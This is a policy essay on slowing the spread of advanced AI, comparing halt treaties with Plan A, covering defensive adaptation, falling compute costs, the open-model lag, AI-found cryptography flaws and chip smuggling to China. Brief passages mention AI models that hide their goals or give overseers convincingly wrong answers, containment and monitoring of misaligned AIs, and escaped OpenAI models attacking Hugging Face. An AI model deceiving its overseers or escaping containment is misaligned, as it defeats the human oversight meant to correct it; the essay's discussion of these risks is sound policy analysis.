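The authors are sympathetic to the halt proposed in Plan S but expect it to collapse. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about thirty years before lapsing. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted less than three years before the United States left. If a halt collapsed, the race would start again, perhaps at a more dangerous moment. The authors would therefore rather use the time while a deal holds to make progress on alignment.

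An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 57% chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. If the yearly risk is 2%, those chances rise to 80% and 55%. Long agreements are possible. The nuclear treaty has lasted more than half a century, and the START treaties lasted nearly three times as long as Plan A would need.

Secret projects are another reason not to wait. The paper estimates that a government using the few chips it had managed to hide would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and training methods would keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI model. MIRI would ban research into these improvements. The AI Futures Project would slow it down, but fears that stopping it completely would require authoritarian measures.

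Alexander adds that AI could help prevent other disasters, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He considers dangerous AI the greater threat over the next five years, but thinks the balance would shift after decades of delay.

The authors are still uncertain. They say that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable and doubt that stronger AIs would help much with safety. In an online discussion of the scenario, one author at the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". They think the best version of Plan S would halt development for several years and then resume it under a careful plan, which is not very different from Plan A.

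| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train | All new training at first, then anything above a shared ceiling that rises to top human level |
| What continues | Use of existing models, small training runs, research on specific applications | Commercial AI, construction of data centres, alignment research by AIs |
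| For how long | No end date; possibly decades | From 2029 to about 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| Who decides to resume | The Executive Council, unanimously; at first only the United States and China | The United States and China, once they are confident that AI is aligned |
| What non-members get | No AI chips or chipmaking machines; rented computing power under supervision; sanctions and possibly attack if they train above the limit | Countries that accept the rules get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but little say |

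### What critics say, and how the authors reply

Many researchers think a long halt is unnecessary because human-level AIs could do the alignment research, so a short pause might be enough. This is close to Plan A, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both pursued versions of the idea. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such AIs may not be clever enough to solve alignment quickly, and that cleverer ones would be more dangerous to build. The AIs might also be misaligned, and people would then have to get honest work from AIs they couldn't trust. Their treaty would let governments end the halt early if alignment turned out to be easy.

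That reply supports preparing for a long halt but doesn't show that the halt would last. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the treaty for as long as necessary "may not be practical". They imagine that governments might one day have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

The draft is also out of date. It lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. In early 2026, AI agents took over much of the programming work, and AI companies now use them in their own research. Inspectors would therefore have to check what people use the models for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues say that checking use is much harder, and warn that it may become impossible as AI improves.

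MIRI's Nate Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that Plan A would work. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares says people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the correct answer is likely to be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that people who had come that far would not want to hear it. His best hope is that Plan A would turn up enough alarming evidence to make governments switch to a halt.

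Plan A relies on containment, constant monitoring and experiments on deliberately misaligned AIs to catch such mistakes, and it would extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved. Those measures make an escape less likely but offer less protection against Soares's worry, because an AI that cannot leave its data centre can still give its overseers a convincing wrong answer.

The researcher Tom Davidson has a different objection, which he calls the "dry tinder" problem. Plan A builds huge numbers of new data centres while forbidding companies to use them for certain research. If the deal collapsed in 2036, both countries would resume the race with far more chips and far better AIs than they had in 2029. If MIRI's halt collapsed, the result would be less dangerous in this respect, because members would have stopped improving their models and the council could have limited chip production.

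The proposed answer is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to take the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia.

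This would work only if each government were willing to destroy some of its most valuable property during a crisis, and if Canadians and Mongolians agreed to host it. Larsen accepts that the construction is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious threat, inspections are reliable and the destruction would really happen. If any of those conditions fails, a version of Plan A that limits the supply of chips would be safer.

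Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan is only half of a deal because it has no real decision procedures. The plan explains at length how each government would see what the other was doing, but much less about how they would settle a disagreement. *Executive summary* quotes the plan as saying that if one side dislikes the other's research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

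Suppose that in 2034 American testers find signs that a new model is hiding its goals. The United States wants to keep the current limit, but China thinks the tests are flawed and wants to raise it. Under MIRI's treaty the limit would stay, because both countries must agree to change it. Plan A needs a similar rule, or the first serious dispute about safety could end the deal.

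## Building defences instead of restricting access

Export controls, licences and treaties are meant to restrict who can get dangerous AI. Some researchers think these measures can only delay criminals and terrorists from getting it. They want governments to use the delay to prepare for attacks, so that dangerous AI does less harm once it spreads.

### Why a lasting ban gets harder to enforce

Toner accepts most of the case for nonproliferation. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to release a new pathogen or hack critical infrastructure, that some people would try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she does not think a strict and lasting ban is the only way to manage the danger.

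Her objection starts from the falling cost of any given AI ability. Toner says that something that needed one of the world's largest computing clusters can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government enforcing a ban could begin by watching a handful of companies, but would later have to watch universities and small firms, and eventually anyone with a good computer. At each stage it would intrude on more people and be more likely to miss somebody.

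She compares this to an imaginary world in which advances in nuclear technology keep reducing the uranium needed for a small bomb. Inspectors could start by monitoring large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner therefore values nonproliferation mainly for the delay it provides. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first becomes apparent and when it becomes widely available. Companies lengthen the buffer by keeping their best models private, which delays comparable open models. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting defenders start earlier. Some developers run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp"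 of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

She acknowledges that her argument covers neither frontier targets nor loss of control, and she does not promise that adaptation will work even against misuse. She writes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances". That warning matters more now that AI is improving so quickly.

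### What a ban would cost

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists known for describing AI as a "normal technology", make a more political argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had written that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They define an extraordinary intervention by three marks:

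- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A policy with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention, and they think voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time. They object to the measures needed to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation permanently. A government would have to restrict open-weight models, and even paid access to capable closed ones, and continually decide which research people may publish. By their definition, a licensing law that Congress passed after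 open debate would be less extraordinary than the White House's sudden ban on Mythos in June, though it would still be precautionary and apply to companies.

They compare AI nonproliferation to the American government's attempt to control encryption software, mostly in the 1990s. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. They imposed export controls, proposed a built-in way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and decisions by the executive branch eventually undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

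The encryption case is good evidence that software spreads despite controls, but weaker evidence that its spread will do little harm. Encryption mainly protects people, so its spread made most of them safer. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and a model that helps design pathogens might help attackers more than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Americans have sometimes accepted new government powers in response to a technology, as when dynamite terrorism led to more FBI surveillance.

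Their other main claim is that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that their plan covers chips, stolen weights and paid access. But all three parts are meant to stop people from getting a capable model, and a single company that publishes its weights gets around them all.

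### What defenders could do

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by the point at which they interrupt an attack. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving away passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find, and defend against the rest by training employees to recognise such emails. As a remedy if the criminal still gets in, it can keep false documents on its servers to make the stolen files less useful.

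Here are the main proposals from Bernardi and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan, arranged in the same way:

| Purpose | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make an attack harder to attempt | Detect intrusions sooner; agree with other countries on prosecuting attackers | Screen orders for synthetic DNA; track dangerous materials |
| Defend: make an attempt less likely to succeed | Use the best AI models to find and fix flaws; pay people who report them; test hospitals, schools and power grids | Develop vaccines that work against many pathogens; stockpile protective equipment |
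| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Keep backup systems and rapid repair plans; compensate victims | Detect outbreaks early; build factories that can quickly make new vaccines and treatments |

Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers her list only as a sketch. But most of these measures would also help against natural epidemics and attacks that did not involve AI, so a government that overestimated the danger from AI would not have wasted all the money it spent on them.

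The record on cyberattacks is fairly encouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders adopted them widely and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. The early internet was much less secure, though, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

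Several of the biological defences also restrict access, but to physical materials instead of AI. DNA suppliers, for example, can act as a chokepoint by refusing suspicious orders. Unlike software, physical DNA cannot be downloaded, and an attacker must still obtain equipment and learn laboratory skills that are hard to pick up from written instructions. Governments that guard more of these steps rely less on any one of them.

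All this would require legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to change how they operate. An executive order against a few AI companies is far simpler. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the slower kind of policymaking and suspect that this is why restriction looks attractive. Their admission weakens their own case, because the defences would protect nobody if the government never built them.

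### How fast the cost of an ability falls

The case against a lasting ban depends on how quickly the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls. Researchers disagree widely about how large the yearly drop is for a given ability.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a yearly improvement of about 1.6 times when training data and model size stay the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the common estimate of three times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds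 rates of 16 to 60 in recent models but expects about 20 for the following year.

To see what these rates mean, suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it is $100 million divided by rᵗ. It reaches $1 million when rᵗ = 100, which gives:

t = ln(100) / ln(r)

If r is 3, this comes to 4.61 / 1.10, or about 4.2 years. If r is 10, it is 4.61 / 2.30, or 2 years.

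| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 9.8 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 20 times | 1.5 years |

These times assume that chip prices stay the same. If chips also deliver 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, a rate of 3 becomes 3.9, and the wait falls from 4.2 years to 3.4.

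The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's excludes gains from better data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of the progress. All the estimates rest on limited data about a few models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade could be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole field. People with very little hardware may therefore benefit less than the averages suggest. But one H100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds, so somebody with a small cluster and several months could do far larger training runs, to which the 20-fold figure doesn't apply.

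Experience with older models fits the lower-middle part of this range. According to Bernardi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. This means the price fell by a factor of about 3.2 each year. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more compute than GPT-3.

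Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) found that greater efficiency gives more people access to a given AI capability but also helps the leaders advance. Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient. A university can now build a model that used to require ten times its budget. A leading company can use the same method to build a more capable model than before, as though it had ten times as many chips.

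Because the leading AI developers usually reach a dangerous ability first, testing their models can warn everyone else. Defenders with access to these models may also have better tools than attackers. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, for instance when one generation of AI defends against hacks by the previous one. It helps only where the main problem is a lack of intelligence, though. A better model can find a flaw in a hospital's software, but someone at the hospital still has to install the update.

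### How long before anyone can download it

Most attackers would download a model instead of training one, so the lag between the best closed and best open models is a better guide to the length of the buffer than the cost of training is.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this lag for hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as a closed Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders. AISI cautions that open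 models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos made in April.

Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap may be somewhat wider in practice, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

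Open models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, helps explain how developers with far fewer chips keep up. In an early example, a small model distilled from BERT, a 2018 language model, kept 97% of the original's ability and took only 3% as much compute to train. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy it, and The Economist reports complaints that Chinese companies are training their models on American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025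 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Z.ai still produced the best open hacking model a few months later. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of that came from distillation rather than their own research.

Because distillation copies an existing model, it lets a company catch up cheaply but doesn't show it how to get ahead. A developer that keeps its model private therefore lengthens the buffer both by denying attackers the model and by preventing competitors from copying it.

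These figures support Toner's view that a lasting ban on a fixed ability would fail. But they also mean defenders have less time than she hoped. She wrote of open models arriving after "months or years", and for hacking the delay is now about half a year.

### When attackers move faster

In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Even half a year is very little time to rebuild the computer systems of a hospital or a water company. The companies also wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

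Fixing a flaw can help attackers. The developers of the Firefox browser publish their repairs before the update reaches users, and a careful reader can tell from a repair where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a newer open model, had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers can ship updates faster or publish the repairs later, but users who are slow to update would remain vulnerable.

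Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's escaped models attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, but about different organisations. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could start using a new model during an attack, while a small hospital may have nobody who could.

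Defending against biological threats is even harder, because vaccines take much longer to produce than software fixes. If a model made it much easier to design new viruses, defenders could still need years to prepare when an open version appeared.

When defences are slow to build, even a short delay in the release of an open model can be valuable. Suppose that hospitals need 12 months to fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit, and that an open model with the same ability appears after six. The hospitals are then exposed for six months. If regulators can hold back the open model for another three months, they halve the exposure. However, the delay doesn't shorten the exposure if hospitals put off the work until the open model is out.

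Most people in this debate would accept some delay. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting access might help in the short run. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders access first, which is close to her own view. People disagree mainly about whether to try to stop the spread of an ability indefinitely, and whether governments would ever give up powers they had taken to gain a few months.

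### A test case: AI and codebreaking

In late 2026, AI companies made a discovery that both sides could cite as an example. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying the primes 61 and 53 to get 3,233 is quick. Finding those primes from 3,233 takes longer, and no publicly known method has been able to do the same for numbers hundreds of digits long on ordinary computers. Quantum computers might one day solve some of these problems, so cryptographers have spent years developing replacements based on different mathematics, called post-quantum cryptography.

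On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. The companies had told the US government before the announcement, and on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, urged an immediate move to post-quantum systems.

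Officials described the danger inconsistently. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but the same day it said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

The dispute is about whether AI companies should continue their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the companies to stop and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough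 compute, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, wrote that on December 8 the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She thinks researchers who find a flaw in a system people rely on should be careful about what they publish, so that others have time to fix it. But she would let them keep looking for flaws, because people trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country could keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial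 interest in the subject.

The companies' experience supports her on that last point. Two of them found weaknesses independently, so a third could as well. A pause in the United States would not bind a laboratory in China. If American researchers stopped looking, they might not learn which codes had become unsafe until somebody exploited the weaknesses against them.

Research published in July is even better evidence for her. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in everyday use. If the company had avoided such research, engineers might have adopted HAWK and then had to replace it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI had become good at codebreaking at the best possible time, because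 the world was already changing its codes. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would defeat all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

The officials' fear of theft is still reasonable. A secret file describing how to break a common code would be one of the most valuable things a spy could steal, and it cannot leak if nobody has discovered the method. A spy agency can also record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns how, even if the code has since been changed. Even a few months' delay would keep some of those messages secret for longer. A brief pause while the companies improved their security could therefore have been sensible, but an indefinite one would have the weaknesses of any other ban on a fixed ability.

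The reported request also comes close to what Kapoor and Narayanan call an extraordinary intervention. Officials made it in secret, as a precaution, and directed it at the companies instead of at attackers. As a request, it was milder than a ban. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider role to a secret regulatory regime, under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but praises the handling of the encryption problem as proactive.

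So far, the response looks much like Toner's adaptation buffer. The companies have restricted access to what they found, and everyone else has a warning and a replacement to install. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now. If open models trail by four to seven months, models as capable as the ones that found the weaknesses could be free to download between April and July 2027. They may well arrive later, because AISI counts the lag from a model's release and these models are still unreleased. Attacks may come later still, because they might need more compute than most criminals can get. But many banks, hospitals and government offices will struggle to switch by the middle of 2027.

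Cryptography is an unusually favourable case for defence because fear of quantum computers had led researchers to prepare new codes before AI threatened the old ones. Nobody has a similar defence ready for a population with no immunity to an engineered virus, so a year's delay would probably be worth more in biology than in codebreaking.

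## Can chips be kept from the states that are denied them?

A state that cannot legally buy advanced AI chips can smuggle them, rent them in another country or make its own. China does all three. Russia, Iran and North Korea make no competitive AI chips, so they depend on smuggling, renting and models that others have published. The evidence on China is fairly detailed, but little is known about the other three countries.

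### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The most thorough public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total through 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a third of the AI compute in China. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For one estimate, it collected cases from indictments and news investigations, which alleged that about 157,000 chips had gone missing or gone to China. Many were newer than the H100, so they amounted to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised the figure to account for undetected smuggling and arrived at about 530,000.

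The other estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. After adding an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, they arrived at about 700,000 chips.

The estimated total depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If journalists and prosecutors had found 80% of all smuggling, the total would be 150,000 / 0.8, or about 190,000. If they had found 25%, Epoch AI's middle guess, it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million.

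Other estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not independent, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same method. CNAS (2025) also reports finding 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers mentioned implied about 100,000 H100s, though the report calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

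Customs records provide a better check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, since a smuggler has to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials but not Chinese ones. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is large enough to take seriously.

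### Prosecutions and Jensen Huang's testimony

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two other men with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia servers to China. According to the indictment, the company that bought the servers had nowhere to store or use so many, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, one of the other defendants, signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*).

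On December 8 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him and the others of diverting servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers. Prosecutors allege that Liaw had a broker buy more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed through a Japanese front company. They also say Shao owns a firm that makes components for Chinese missiles and radar. If that is true, some of the people buying smuggled chips have ties to China's weapons industry, but it does not show that the chips were used for weapons work.

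Most of the other known cases are far smaller. The chip counts here are Epoch AI's:

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | H100-equivalents | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | About 80,000 | 141,000 | US charges in March and December 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | US charges against an alleged associate in December 2026 |
| Aperia and Li Ming | About 15,600 | 15,600 | Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 |
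| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea in the United States in 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | 1,600 | US charges in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | US charges in November 2025 |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI treated them as separate in its April estimate, but the December indictment links them, so the total may count some chips twice. The double count is probably small if it involves only the servers bought through the Japanese company, because 1,000 servers with eight chips each would hold 8,000 chips.

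The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing import and inspection records. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own inspections of Megaspeed's data centres accounted for only about 86,000.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them.

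Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections at its data centres. Mollman reports Huang's explanation that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of its equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said there was no evidence of diversion. He replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. His testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but he gave no figure that would narrow the estimates.

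### Renting chips abroad

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such remote use was generally legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, much of it rented.

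Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips for their data centres abroad. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that for 18 months the rules may have been unclear enough to let such subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether this gap had existed.

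The November rule limits large rentals by Chinese companies but exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of China's largest developers of both recommender systems and language models. The same chips can train either, so data centres will have to check what such customers do with them.

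### What China can make for itself

China's own chips are improving, but production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so they add up to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

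Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip output for now. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that another 430,000 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will have to rely on domestic suppliers, which are expanding quickly from a very low base. Smuggling would help, but even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories made for it, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

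From about 2028, the speed of each chip will become a bigger problem. Without the best lithography machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC. Huawei could make up for this by using larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random, the share of good pieces is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area in square centimetres. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of pieces measuring 6.65 square centimetres would be good, compared with 45% of pieces measuring 4 square centimetres. Huawei's previous chip used pieces of about the larger size, and the Ascend 950 uses pieces of about the smaller size, probably because Huawei wanted more working chips.

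Huawei can also make up for some of the weakness of each chip by connecting more of them, but this takes a lot of electricity. One of its systems links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia whose computers use 170 megawatts to provide 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what OpenAI's chips and their buildings used in 2025. The site has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

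Chinese companies can still train large models on domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a company known mainly for food delivery, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Controls on foreign chips therefore make training in China slower and more expensive but do not prevent it.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

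China has received only about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, but its best models trail American ones by months rather than the two years or more expected from the shortage alone. Distillation, smuggled or rented chips, and published research help Chinese developers catch up. They can also put a large share of their chips into a few training runs.

A shortage of chips probably does more to limit how many people can use those models. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. Low prices and strong competition in China also hold down revenue, so it is only a rough guide. But a company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and running experiments, and tests of its best model do not measure what it gave up.

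### Russia, Iran and North Korea

No public estimate of AI compute in these three countries is nearly as detailed as those for China. Most of what is known comes from company announcements, leaked trade records, and AI companies' reports on hackers who used their products.

Russia has the most hardware. In 2021, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the internet company Yandex had three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to around 1,200 H100s. Supplies continued after the sanctions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers designed for AI to Russia within five months, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight advanced chips, so this route alone could have supplied almost 9,000. These figures are old and incomplete, and Russia may have many more chips now.

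Russian companies have used the chips to train and adapt models. In November 2025 the state-owned Sberbank published a model with 702 billion weights, which it said it had trained from scratch. Yandex used a cheaper method for YandexGPT 5 Pro, starting from the published weights of Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. Sanctions on American chips don't restrict the use of published weights.

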